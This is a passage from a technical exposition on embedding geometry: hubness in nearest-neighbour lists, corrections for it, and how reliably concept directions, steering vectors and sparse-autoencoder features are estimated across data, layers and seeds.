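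The training objective is one guide to choosing an inner product. If a model was trained using cosines, as contrastive models are, the ordinary cosine is the natural choice, and whitening would undo part of the structure learned in training. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give another argument for the ordinary inner product in image models. Suppose that linear classifiers trained on only some combinations of concepts, such as cats on people, must also classify the rest correctly, such as people on cats. Suppose also that their predicted probabilities must not depend on which combinations were in the training data. Uselis and colleagues prove that, for classifiers trained by gradient descent, the directions of different concepts must then be orthogonal. The second requirement is idealised,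 as they acknowledge. In CLIP and similar models, they found that the directions were close to orthogonal, and that models with more of this structure classified unseen combinations more accurately.

The other is how later layers use the vectors. If the next step multiplies them by a matrix W, then setting M = WᵀW compares Wx with Wy, because (Wx)·(Wy) = xᵀWᵀWy. At the last layer, setting M = Cov(γ) compares the vectors' effects on the tokens' scores. For attention keys, the average over actual queries serves the same purpose. In the middle of the residual stream, many later layers use the same vector in different ways, so no single matrix is the obvious choice. The ordinary cosine is at least well defined there, and centring is a reasonable default.

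When the reason for choosing a particular M is weak, it helps to compute the nearest-neighbour list after centring only, after removing a few top components, and after whitening with a small and a larger τ. Each version needs its own baseline of random pairs, because every correction changes how unrelated vectors score. Fake covariance matrices, like those of Acharya and colleagues, show whether the real directions matter or only the damping. If "ferry" stays among the ten nearest neighbours of a bridge vector in every version, its place doesn't depend on the choice of M. A word such as "tunnel" that appears only after whitening should be reported as a neighbour under whitening, and the low-variance directions that put it on the list should be checked for noise.

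## Vectors that appear in too many neighbourhoods

A vector may stay on a neighbour list under every choice of inner product because it is on nearly every list. If "ferry" is among the ten nearest neighbours of a bridge vector, but also of vectors for tax law and the past tense, its place on the bridge vector's list is weak evidence of a link with bridges. To check for this, one has to compute the neighbours of every vector in the collection, not just the bridge vector, and count how many lists include "ferry".

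### Counting appearances

The k-occurrence of a vector x, written N_k(x), is the number of other vectors that have x among their k nearest neighbours. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) call vectors with a very high k-occurrence hubs, and vectors with a k-occurrence at or near zero anti-hubs. Each vector has k nearest neighbours, so the average k-occurrence is exactly k, and every extra place a hub takes in a neighbour list leaves one fewer for the other vectors. Someone who explores a representation space by moving from neighbour to neighbour will keep arriving at hubs and may never reach an anti-hub.

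The usual measure of hubness is the skewness of the k-occurrences,

$$S_{N_k}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(N_k-k)^3\big]}{\sigma^3}$$

where σ is their standard deviation. It is zero if the counts spread symmetrically around k, and large if a few counts are far above it. If places on the lists went to vectors at random, the counts would roughly follow a Poisson distribution. For k = 10 that means a standard deviation of 3.2 and a skewness of 0.32, so a vector on 100 lists is far beyond anything chance would produce.

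The vector m = (0, 0, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each of four vectors around it: (0.6, 0, 0.8), (−0.6, 0, 0.8), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). The cosine between any two of those four is at most 0.64. With k = 1, m is therefore the nearest neighbour of all four, but only one of them can be in m's neighbour list. The k-occurrences, or the number of neighbour lists each vector appears in, are 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a skewness of 1.29. Each extra dimension allows two more outer vectors at the same angles, so in 768 dimensions a single vector can be the nearest neighbour of 1,534 others.

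### Why central points win

Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 points with independent, normally distributed coordinates and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of another, by Euclidean distance. The skewness of these counts was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

The reason is that distances concentrate: as the number of dimensions grows, they become nearly equal relative to their size. In 100 dimensions, a point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 100 squared coordinates. It averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so nearly all points lie about 10 units from the centre. The squared distance between two points is

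$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,x\cdot y$$

which averages 200, since the dot product averages zero. Distances between points have a standard deviation of only 7% of their mean, compared with 42% in 3 dimensions.

In 3 dimensions, a typical point is 1.6 units from the centre and its five nearest neighbours are within about 0.2 units, so a point at the centre would not be among them. In 100 dimensions, the five nearest neighbours are about 11 units away and the centre is only 10 units away, so a point exactly at the centre would be the nearest neighbour of most other points.

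No point lies at the centre, but some lie slightly closer to it than the rest. Consider a point 8.6 units from the centre, which is two standard deviations closer than usual. Its squared distance from a typical point averages about 173 instead of 200. The dot-product term varies between pairs, with a standard deviation of about 20. The reduction of 27 is larger than this standard deviation, and it applies to the point's squared distance from every other point. Radovanović and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed points, this gap in average distance keeps growing with the number of dimensions.

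Real data follow the same pattern less strictly. Across 50 data sets, skewness had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions are needed to describe the data. The hubs tended to lie near the centre of their own cluster rather than that of the whole collection.

### The same effect in cosines

Cosine similarity ignores length, so a vector can't become a hub by being short. It can become one by pointing close to the mean direction that the vectors share. Let m be the unit vector in that direction, and split a query q and a candidate y, both of length 1, into a part along m and a part at right angles to it:

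$$q=a\,m+q', \qquad y=b\,m+y', \qquad \cos(q,y)=ab+q'\cdot y'$$

Only the second term depends on what the particular query and candidate have in common. The first term raises the similarity of candidates with a large b to every query whose a is positive.

Suppose that a is 0.9 for every query and that the query-specific term has a standard deviation of 0.03. If one candidate's b is 0.1 higher than another's, the first candidate scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 higher before the query-specific terms are added. The difference between those two terms has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2 ≈ 0.042, so an advantage of 0.09 is 2.1 standard deviations. The first candidate therefore outranks the second for about 98% of queries, whatever the queries mean.

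Among 10,000 candidates without a head start, the ten best for a given query have specific terms above about 0.093. The favoured candidate needs a specific term of only 0.003 to rank among them, which it reaches for 46% of queries. In a collection of that size, its k-occurrence would be about 4,600, compared with an average of 10.

High dimension makes this worse by shrinking the specific term. If q′ and y′ pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, the term's standard deviation would be about 0.01, and a head start of 0.03 would be enough to produce the same 98%.

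Vectors spread evenly over the sphere don't produce such hubs. They have no mean direction, and rotating the sphere doesn't change their distribution, so every candidate has the same expected k-occurrence. Nielsen and Hansen (2023) show this in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* with normally distributed points, which become evenly spread when scaled to length 1. In the highest dimension they tried, this scaling reduced the skewness of k-occurrence from 11.6 to 0.37, close to the 0.32 expected by chance.

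Learned representations are seldom spread so evenly. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) follows earlier work in tracing hubs to differences in density. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on its more crowded side, so nearest-neighbour lists fill up with points from dense regions. This can also happen on a sphere, and around many centres at once. Deleting the worst hubs doesn't help much, because the next most central points become hubs instead.

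### Hubs in language models

Some hubs in language models are useful and others are noise. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, studied five models with roughly 7 billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo, OPT, Mistral and Llama 3. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three corpora, and defined a hub as anything with a k-occurrence of at least 100 when k is 10.

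They first treated next-token prediction as a neighbour search, in which a passage's neighbours are the ten tokens with the highest predicted probability. Skewness was above 40 for every model and corpus. For every model, at least one token appeared on more than 10,000 of the 50,000 neighbour lists.

These prediction hubs are tokens like "the", "and" and the comma. Their k-occurrence rises with their frequency in the corpus the passages come from. For Pythia on passages from Pile10k, a sample of mixed web text, books and code, the correlation was 0.71 with frequencies in Pile10k but 0.25 with frequencies in Bookcorpus, a collection of novels. So the model adapts its frequent predictions to the kind of text. When Pythia's top prediction on Pile10k was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. This may be because frequent tokens are easier to predict, but a correction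 that suppressed hubs would still remove many right answers.

Nielsen and colleagues also prove that distances of the form 1 − p, where p is a token's probability, don't concentrate as the number of dimensions grows, unless the predictions become uniform. But with about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, almost every p is close to 0, so almost every distance is close to 1. Their figures for Pythia imply that the standard deviation of these distances is only 0.2–0.3% of the mean, compared with 7% for normally distributed points in 100 dimensions. So the theorem is weaker evidence that these hubs are benign than their link with word frequency is.

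Comparing passages with passages, or tokens with tokens, produced a different kind of hub. The table shows the results when neighbours are ranked by cosine. Each Pile10k passage is represented by the last layer's hidden state at its last token, and each token by its row of the output matrix.

| Model | Hubs among passages | Highest k-occurrence | Hubs among tokens | Highest k-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
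| Pythia | 156 | 455 | 213 | 480 |
| OLMo | 41 | 220 | 2 | 153 |
| OPT | 180 | 707 | 131 | 17,868 |
| Mistral | 201 | 596 | 42 | 5,908 |
| Llama 3 | 34 | 164 | 157 | 9,633 |

One OPT token is among the ten nearest neighbours of about a third of the vocabulary. The biggest token hubs are mostly junk. OPT's include its padding token and a placeholder called "madeupword0000", and Llama's include fragments of code. Their k-occurrence is almost uncorrelated with their frequency.

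High dimension alone can't explain the token hubs. Pythia's vectors have the same number of dimensions throughout training, yet by cosine its output matrix had no hubs after 16,000 training steps, 8 after 64,000 and 213 after 143,000, when training ended. Nielsen and colleagues do not settle on a cause. A likely one is the shared push on rare tokens described earlier, which may leave tokens that never occur in the training text close to the mean direction.

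The evidence that passage hubs are noise is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues point to hubs that appear near passages on unrelated topics. In one example, a Pythia hub citing work on packing problems is a neighbour of a physics passage, but both passages break off in the middle of a citation. The last hidden state is used to predict the next token, which in both cases should continue the citation, so the two vectors may be close for a good reason.

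### Hubs among images and SAE features

Image embeddings also have hubs. Salvy and colleagues counted k-occurrences for k = 5 in 17 combinations of a data set and an embedding model. They report how often the top 1% of points appear relative to the average point, and what share of points never appear. Without hubs, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average point, and less than 1% of points would never appear.

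Hubness was mildest for DINOv2, an image model from Meta, on ImageNet photographs, where the top 1% of images appeared 4.4 times as often as average and 10% never appeared. It was worst for VGG16, an older network, on pictures of bedrooms, where the figures were 16.6 times and 31%. Both results use ordinary distance. Scaling the vectors to length 1, which gives the cosine ranking, reduced the average for the top 1% across all combinations of model and dataset from 8.8 to 6.0 times, and the share of anti-hubs from 20% to 12%. Differences in length therefore caused some of the hubness, but most of it remained after scaling.

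These measurements cover tokens, passages and images, but not SAE decoder vectors. The crowding measure of Lim and colleagues is similar, but it measures how close a feature's own neighbours are, while k-occurrence counts how many other features have it among their k nearest neighbours. Anyone with a neighbour list from an SAE should count k-occurrences in that dictionary. For 16,384 features, this takes about 134 million cosines, which a graphics card computes in seconds.

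It is best to leave out dead features and duplicates before counting k-occurrences, because exact copies can create hubs that have nothing to do with geometry. Nielsen and Hansen found 268 blank texts in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts. Ten had k-occurrences above 100, and 252 had a k-occurrence of zero, probably because blank texts have identical vectors and the search breaks the tie by returning the same ten copies each time.

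### Correcting for popularity

*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the remedies into centring, which spreads the vectors more evenly, and scaling, which adjusts each similarity to account for how often the vectors involved appear in neighbourhoods.

The simplest form of centring, subtracting the mean μ, makes the vectors add up to zero, so for any candidate y,

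$$\sum_x (x-\mu)\cdot(y-\mu)=0$$

and no candidate has a higher average dot product than another. This removes the head start from the shared direction, apart from small differences that return when the cosine divides by the new lengths. It does nothing about hubs at the centres of separate clusters, because one mean can't be at every centre.

Local scaling measures distance relative to how crowded each vector's surroundings are. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, give the original version and a more stable variant:

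$$\mathrm{LS}(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,y)^2}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}\right), \qquad d'(x,y)=\frac{d(x,y)}{\sqrt{r_x\,r_y}}$$

Here d is the original distance, σₓ is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour, and rₓ is the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. LS is a similarity, so higher means closer, while d′ is a distance. Suppose a hub is 0.5 from x and has r = 0.4, and another candidate is 0.6 from x and has r = 0.9. We can leave out rₓ because it is the same for both. The adjusted distances are then 0.5/√0.4 = 0.79 for the hub and 0.6/√0.9 = 0.63 for the other candidate, so the other candidate now ranks as closer to x.

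Mutual proximity asks whether two vectors are close by the standards of both. It is the share of the n vectors that are farther from x than y is and also farther from y than x is:

$$\mathrm{MP}(x,y)=\frac{\big|\{j: d(x,j)>d(x,y)\}\cap\{j: d(y,j)>d(y,x)\}\big|}{n}$$

Suppose a hub is the nearest neighbour of x, but x is only the 3,000th nearest of 10,000 vectors to the hub. Their mutual proximity is then at most about 0.70. If another vector is the 50th nearest to x, and x is the 100th nearest to that vector, their mutual proximity is at least 0.985.

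Cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, works directly with cosines. Lample, Conneau and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for matching words between languages:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x,y)=2\cos(x,y)-c(x)-c(y)$$

where c is a vector's mean cosine with its k nearest neighbours, taken from the other language in their case. Within a single SAE dictionary and with k = 10, c is exactly the crowding measure of Lim and colleagues. For a given x, c(x) is the same for every candidate, so CSLS changes the ranking only by penalising candidates in crowded places.

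Pan and colleagues show that another method, the inverted softmax, also amounts to a penalty on each candidate. It ranks candidates by

$$\cos(q,y)-\tau\,\log\sum_{q_i}\exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(q_i,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

where the sum runs over a set of sample queries and τ is a positive constant. If τ is very large, the penalty equals the candidate's average cosine with those queries, plus a constant. That average is the head start in the earlier example, so the method subtracts precisely what made the candidate a hub. If τ is very small, the penalty is the candidate's highest cosine with any sample query.

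Scaling changes the scores but not the vectors. The scaled scores are no longer cosines, so the random baselines for cosines don't apply to them. They also depend on the collection, so adding new vectors can change the score of an existing pair.

### What the corrections gain

Salvy and colleagues compared how well the methods remove hubs, averaging the results over their image and audio embeddings. For each local method, they used the neighbourhood size that worked best.

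| Method | Frequency of the top 1%, relative to average | Never appear |
|---|---|---|
| Original distance | 8.8 | 20% |
| Vectors scaled to length 1 | 6.0 | 12% |
| Mutual proximity (assuming normally distributed distances) | 4.5 | 8% |
| Local scaling, original version | 4.1 | 5% |
| CSLS | 3.2 | 4% |
| Local scaling, average distance | 3.1 | 3% |
| The same, repeated until it settles | 1.7 | 0% |

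Removing hubs doesn't necessarily make the neighbours better, since neighbour lists drawn at random would have hardly any hubs either. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore tested whether a vector's neighbours belong to its class. On 30 data sets, they predicted each item's class by a majority vote among its five nearest neighbours, first with no correction, then with the average-distance version of local scaling, and then with mutual proximity.

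The corrections helped more when the k-occurrences were more skewed. In the 13 data sets with a skewness above 1.4, the corrections raised accuracy significantly in 21 of 26 comparisons. In the other 17 data sets, they did so in only 3 of 34. No correction made accuracy significantly worse. The largest gain was for tweets about musicians, where the skewness was 14.6 and local scaling raised accuracy from 26.6% to 53.0%.

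Sentence embeddings show the same dependence. Nielsen and Hansen tested four public Sentence-BERT models, which learn to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Their best correction combines mutual proximity with f-norm, which replaces the values in each coordinate with normally distributed numbers in the same order, then scales every vector to length 1. On 20 Newsgroups, the skewness fell from between 6.6 and 11.5 to about 2, and the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell by 7–9%, for example from 29.5% to 27.2%. On two other collections, where the skewness started at only about 2, the error rate barely changed.

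Part of the drop in skewness on 20 Newsgroups comes from the blank texts. Mutual proximity alone left the ten hubs among them in place, but after the combined method every blank text had a k-occurrence between 4 and 17. F-norm breaks ties by giving equal values different ranks, so it moves identical texts apart. This lowers the skewness without improving any text's neighbours. Nielsen and Hansen acknowledge that some of the gain in accuracy may also come from f-norm's effect on rogue dimensions.

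A correction can also make the top of a list worse. Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Are we describing the same sound?*, compared five embedding models with the way musicians group 150 words for piano performances. They applied mutual proximity, with neighbourhoods of eight, to four of the models. Agreement with the musicians rose by about 20% for lists of about eight words but fell for shorter lists. Someone who reads only the first three neighbours might do better with the raw cosines.

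### Hubs worth keeping

A hub can be a general concept that belongs in many neighbourhoods. In the example with five vectors, m points in the average direction of the other four. If those four stand for cars, buses, trams and lorries, m could stand for vehicles, and it would belong on all their lists. It could equally be a padding token that training moved to the same place. The angles are the same in both cases, and every scaling method penalises a vector for appearing on many lists, whatever the cause.

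One can tell them apart by checking which features' lists the hub appears on. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 features has 250 about vehicles, and one hub appears on 200 lists. If 180 of those lists belong to vehicle features, the hub is probably a general vehicle feature. A hub unrelated to vehicles would appear on only about three vehicle lists, because vehicle features make up 1.5% of the dictionary. The features should be grouped by their labels or by what activates them. Grouping them by the same cosines would be circular, because those cosines also determine which lists the hub appears on.

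Hubs that are unused tokens, blank texts or dead features need no such test, because they have no content that could justify their popularity. The simplest approach is to remove them before computing any neighbours. For the remaining entries, a neighbour list should give each one's k-occurrence next to its cosine. In lists of ten, a k-occurrence of 12 is too low to explain why "ferry" appears near the bridge vector, but if it were 4,000, the word's place there would be hardly informative unless it also ranked high after a correction.

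## Whether the directions are reliably estimated

A word embedding or a hidden state is exactly what the network computed, but most learned directions are estimates. Averaging activations over 50 sentences about bridges would give a slightly different vector from averaging over another 50, and an SAE trained from different random initial weights learns a different dictionary. Even if "ferry" has a low k-occurrence and a cosine far above its baseline, it may be close to the bridge vector only because of which sentences were collected. Random error in the estimates makes related concepts look unrelated, and estimates that share data can look related even when the concepts aren't.

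### Noise pulls cosines towards zero

Let a and b be the true directions of two concepts, each of length 1. "True" here means only the direction that the same method would reach with unlimited data. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.6 with its true direction, we can write

$$\hat a=0.6\,a+0.8\,e, \qquad \hat b=0.6\,b+0.8\,f$$

where the errors e and f have length 1 and lie at right angles to a and b respectively. The cosine of the estimates is then

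$$\hat a\cdot\hat b=0.36\,a\cdot b+0.48\,(a\cdot f+e\cdot b)+0.64\,e\cdot f$$

If the errors in the two estimates are independent and point in random directions, the terms they add to the cosine nearly vanish in thousands of dimensions. The observed cosine is then about r_a·r_b times the true one, where r_a and r_b are the cosines between the estimates and their true directions. For example, if r_a·r_b is 0.36, a true cosine of 0.8 appears as 0.36 × 0.8 ≈ 0.29.

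Uneven noise can also reorder a list of neighbours. Suppose we know the bridge direction perfectly. A neighbour with a true cosine of 0.8 and r = 0.6 has a measured cosine of 0.48. It ranks just below a much less related neighbour with a true cosine of 0.5 and r = 0.98, which has a measured cosine of 0.49.

Although r can't be observed directly, it can be estimated from the cosine between two independent estimates of the same direction. Their true cosine is 1, so their observed cosine is about r². Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured this for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth and coldness, in Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Two language models wrote a total of 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, and each direction is the difference in means between the two sides. The table gives the range of medians over the three models.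 The last column gives the AUROC, the probability that a new story from the first side scores higher along the direction than one from the second.

| Stories per side | Cosine of two independent estimates | Implied r | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.81–0.93 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.985–0.997 |

A direction estimated from eight stories per side has an r of roughly 0.6. It already sorts stories well, so it is easy to trust for comparisons it cannot support.

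How reliably a direction is estimated depends on the method as well as the amount of data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimated a direction for one behaviour of an 80-layer model twice, on separate halves of the test items. The two difference-in-means directions had a cosine of 0.82. Two directions from ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, separated held-out items about as well but had a cosine of only 0.29. If two concepts had the same true direction and a researcher estimated both by that ridge method, their cosine would also be about 0.29, and the researcher would conclude that the concepts were only modestly related.

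### Correcting with split halves

The check needs no extra data. Split the examples for each concept into two halves, estimate the direction from each, and compare across halves:

$$\cos(a,b)\approx\frac{\cos(\hat a_1,\hat b_2)}{\sqrt{\cos(\hat a_1,\hat a_2)\,\cos(\hat b_1,\hat b_2)}}$$

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this correction in 1904 for correlations between imperfect tests. If the halves agree at 0.7 for one concept and 0.5 for the other, and the cross-half cosine is 0.3, the corrected value is 0.3/√0.35 ≈ 0.51. The corrected value describes the ideal directions, but the vector someone adds to a model is still noisy. When agreement is very low, the denominator is mostly noise and the corrected value can exceed 1, so it is better to collect more examples.

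An estimate from all the data is more reliable than one from half of it. If two estimates from n examples agree at R, two estimates from m times as many should agree at

$$R_m=\frac{m\,R}{1+(m-1)\,R}$$

because averaging divides the noise's squared length by m. The stories of Scherbakov and colleagues fit this closely. From the agreement at eight stories, the formula predicts 0.91–0.93 at 128, which is what they measured. At 500 stories it predicts about 0.98, but the actual figure was 0.994–0.995. The extra gain probably comes from a change in sampling. In the larger samples each story stayed with its counterpart on the other side, which has the same characters and setting, so chance differences in setting cancel in the subtraction.

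The reliability test has to come after any centring or whitening, since these corrections can remove signal and leave the noise. Suppose the directions share a mean with squared length 9, each has an individual part with squared length 1, and the noise in each estimate has squared length 0.4. Two independent estimates of the same direction then have a cosine of about 10/10.4 = 0.96 before centring and 1/1.4 = 0.71 after. Real concept vectors can be this noisy. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a split-half reliability of about 0.70 for its centred vectors for mathematical concepts in the middle layers. At that reliability, the estimated vectors for two identical concepts would have a cosine of about 0.70.

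The two halves of the prompt set must also be independent in content. If one half contains paraphrases of prompts in the other, both estimates reflect the same quirks of those prompts, so their agreement overstates how reliable they are.

### One comparison set for two concepts

Researchers often subtract the same neutral average n from every concept's average. Suppose the averages for two unrelated concepts, p and q, are orthogonal to each other and to n, and all three have length 1. Then

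$$\cos(p-n,\;q-n)=\frac{n\cdot n}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=\frac12$$

The two directions look related simply because both point away from neutral text. The language directions in Marinov and colleagues' study had the same geometry when they shared a language. Drawing separate neutral texts for each concept doesn't fix this, because their average is still close to n.

Using the same comparison sample for both directions adds a further problem. Suppose the two concepts have no effect on the activations, so the three averages differ only by sampling noise of equal size. The noise in the comparison average n then enters both directions, and their expected cosine is again 0.5. Using a separate comparison sample for each direction fixes this problem. The split-half test also needs a separate comparison sample for each half, because a shared one can make a direction that is entirely noise seem fairly reproducible.

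Subtracting the average of all the concepts makes the result depend on which concepts are in the collection. Scherbakov and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method for emotion vectors, which subtracted the mean of all the other emotions. If most of these are negative, the vector for "calm" mainly captures the difference between positive and negative feeling. In a hypothetical collection of two positive and eight negative emotions, each emotion has a component of +1 or −1 along a common axis of pleasantness, plus one unit in a direction of its own. Before centring, any two emotions of the same sign have a cosine of 0.5. After the mean is subtracted, the two positive emotions have a cosine of 0.71 and any two negative ones have a cosine of 0.06. This difference arises only because the groups are different sizes.

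Contrasting each concept with its own opposite avoids both problems, so Scherbakov and colleagues built their data that way. Each direction then represents the difference between two concepts, and its sign depends on which concept comes first. "Coldness minus warmth" would have a cosine of −0.94 with "empathy minus indifference", so someone who looks only at the highest cosines would miss the most closely related direction.

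If the directions must share a comparison set, the random pairs in the baseline should use it too. One can group texts at random into pseudo-concepts, subtract the same neutral average from each group's average, and compute the cosines between the resulting directions.

### The nearest neighbours of 1,036 concepts

In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth against coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.943 with empathy against indifference, 0.887 with emotional availability against withdrawal and 0.850 with care against harm. Its median cosine with the other concepts is 0.163. The warmth and empathy directions may be distinct, or they may be two noisy estimates of the same direction.

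Scherbakov and colleagues tested how reliable the directions were by splitting each concept's stories into two halves of 500 and estimating the direction from each half. They took the cosine between the two estimates and corrected it for the full set of stories. They also took the cosine between each concept and the nearest other concept, using different halves so that shared sampling noise couldn't inflate it. They converted both cosines into sines, which behave like distances for small angles. For every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the noise.

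The median cosine between directions estimated from half-sets is 0.9945, which implies 0.9972 for full sets, or a sine of 0.074. The median neighbour has a cosine of 0.943 and a sine of 0.333, about 4.5 times as large. With this noise, even a neighbour with a cosine of 0.98 would have a ratio above 2.4. The result therefore shows that sampling noise alone doesn't explain the difference between any two directions, which is a low bar for calling two concepts distinct.

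It also covers only one kind of error. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared directions from one story-writing model's stories with those from the other's, the median cosine for the same concept was about 0.87 in all three language models. With 500 stories per side, sampling noise alone would have left it above 0.99. A cosine of 0.87 corresponds to a sine of 0.49, which is larger than the sine of 0.33 between warmth and empathy. Changing the story-writing model can therefore turn a concept's direction further than changing the concept. Much of that turn may be common to all concepts, in which case each model's stories would still give similar neighbour lists. This happens with prompt formats, where most of the shift between two formats lies in a few directions that the concepts share. But one shouldn't mix directions from different story-writing models or formats in one list.

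Some concepts need far more data than others. The estimated direction converges slowly when the stories on the two sides use similar words. The slowest 5% of concepts in every model include truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization. A pilot with eight stories per side predicts fairly well which concepts will converge slowly, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.82.

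The neighbourhoods looked almost the same in the three models. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues ranked the other 1,035 by cosine in each model, and the median correlation between the models' rankings was 0.987. They conclude that one of the models can stand in for the others. However, they used the same stories for all three, so part of the agreement may come from the texts. As a partial check, they replaced the 60 most distinctive words in the stories for ten concepts with neutral nouns. Eight of the ten directions kept a cosine of 0.94 or more with the original, but one fell to 0.78. Repeating the comparison with different stories for each model would be a stronger test.

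### The same concept at another layer

Rotating the residual stream applies the same rotation to every layer's vectors, so the network's function determines cosines between layers as well as within them. But a concept's direction may change from one layer to the next.

For the mathematical concepts described above, the cosine between a concept's vectors at adjacent layers was 0.88–0.90, and the similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers. Pseudo-concepts drifted at the same rate, so *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* attributes the drift to the residual stream as a whole. Much of the drift is a single transformation shared by all the concepts. An angle-preserving map fitted on three quarters of the concepts predicted the directions of the rest four layers away with cosines of 0.79–0.91, compared with 0.58–0.79 when the vectors were left unchanged.

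Such a map hardly changes which directions are near each other. The full tables of similarities at two layers correlated at 0.98–0.99, even though each direction had turned. The vectors at every layer came from the same texts, so shared sampling noise inflates that figure somewhat. Still, it suggests that a neighbour list within one layer is much more stable than the directions on it, and that a list that mixes layers is hard to interpret. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided such mixing in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by comparing steering vectors for risk-taking within each layer before averaging the absolute cosines.

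*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) followed one SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B, which also drifted across layers. The feature was in layer 28. The most similar decoder vectors in adjacent layers were close to it, and the similarity tended to fall in more distant layers.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, show how the effects of layer, data and method can be hard to separate. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and built vectors meant to make the models acknowledge the hint in their reasoning. They built one vector for each of four kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a note in the metadata, and used a probe to choose its layer. In Gemma 3 12B, the chosen layers were 15, 12, 7 and 41. Three of the four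 vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, while the one from layer 7 had slightly negative cosines with the rest. The vectors in the two smaller models showed no consistent alignment, and one pair in Gemma 3 4B had a cosine of −0.84.

When Nguyen and colleagues built vectors for the four hints at a single middle layer, the average cosine was 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in the three models. The common layer may not explain these values, because the method had also changed. The vectors came from templated answers instead of the models' own, and if the templates share wording across hints, that would raise the cosines by itself. The 0.82 in the first comparison is also odd because it is between vectors from layers 15 and 41. A rogue dimension present in many layers could produce both that value and the −0.84. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with random directions would not reveal such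 a dimension.

Their comparison across question sets includes a clearer case of shared training data. In Gemma 3 12B, the GPQA and MMLU vectors had a cosine of 0.78. A vector trained on all three sets pooled had cosines of 0.91 and 0.72 with them, but its training data includes theirs, so only the 0.78 compares vectors trained on separate data.

For one kind of hint, they also compared the vector estimated from the model's own answers with the one estimated from templates at the same layer. The cosine was 0.80 in Gemma 3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen 3.5 9B. Some of their vectors were estimated from as few as 41 answers that acknowledge the hint, so a low cosine may mean that the methods find different directions, or only that one of the estimates is poor. Splitting the data for each method in half and comparing the vectors from the two halves would distinguish these explanations.

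### SAE features across seeds and dictionary sizes

An SAE usually trains on so many activations that sampling noise is a minor concern. It is less certain which of many possible dictionaries the SAE will learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,072 latents trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features recurred with another seed. SAEs that limit the number of active features directly (TopK) depended more on the seed than SAEs that penalise the total activation. If a feature's nearest neighbours recur at the same rate as other features, only about three of its ten nearest would recur with another seed.

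Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more hopeful in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" directions from a fixed set, and prove that under certain conditions a sparse dictionary recovers the most common atoms first. Larger dictionaries should then keep what smaller ones found and add rarer features. They trained SAEs of up to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine of at least 0.7. SAEs of 16,384 latents trained on different texts shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components mostly shared none.

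The two results are compatible, since 30% of 131,072 is still about 39,000 features, far more than the smaller dictionaries contain. Peng and colleagues also found that common features are more likely to persist. A bridge feature is therefore more trustworthy if it is active in one text in a thousand than if it is active in one in a million.

The angles between features may change from one SAE to another even when the features persist. Peng and colleagues studied features for words that begin with "a", "ab", "ac" and so on, in SAEs for Google's Gemini Embedding 2. They picked the best feature for each of 23 prefixes, which gave 22 distinct directions and 231 pairs. The median cosine was 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072. The random level in 3,072 dimensions is 0.018, so the directions for the same prefixes are clearly related in the smaller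 dictionary but not in the larger one, although the network is the same.

Their explanation is that a small dictionary without room for separate "pet", "cat" and "dog" atoms can store the mixtures pet + cat and pet + dog instead. If the three atoms are orthogonal and equally long, these mixtures have a cosine of 0.5, while the separate atoms in a larger dictionary have a cosine of zero. Real dictionaries contain such mixtures. In one with 2,048 latents, the feature for "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the large dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction, and the feature for "ap" had a similar share of "a".

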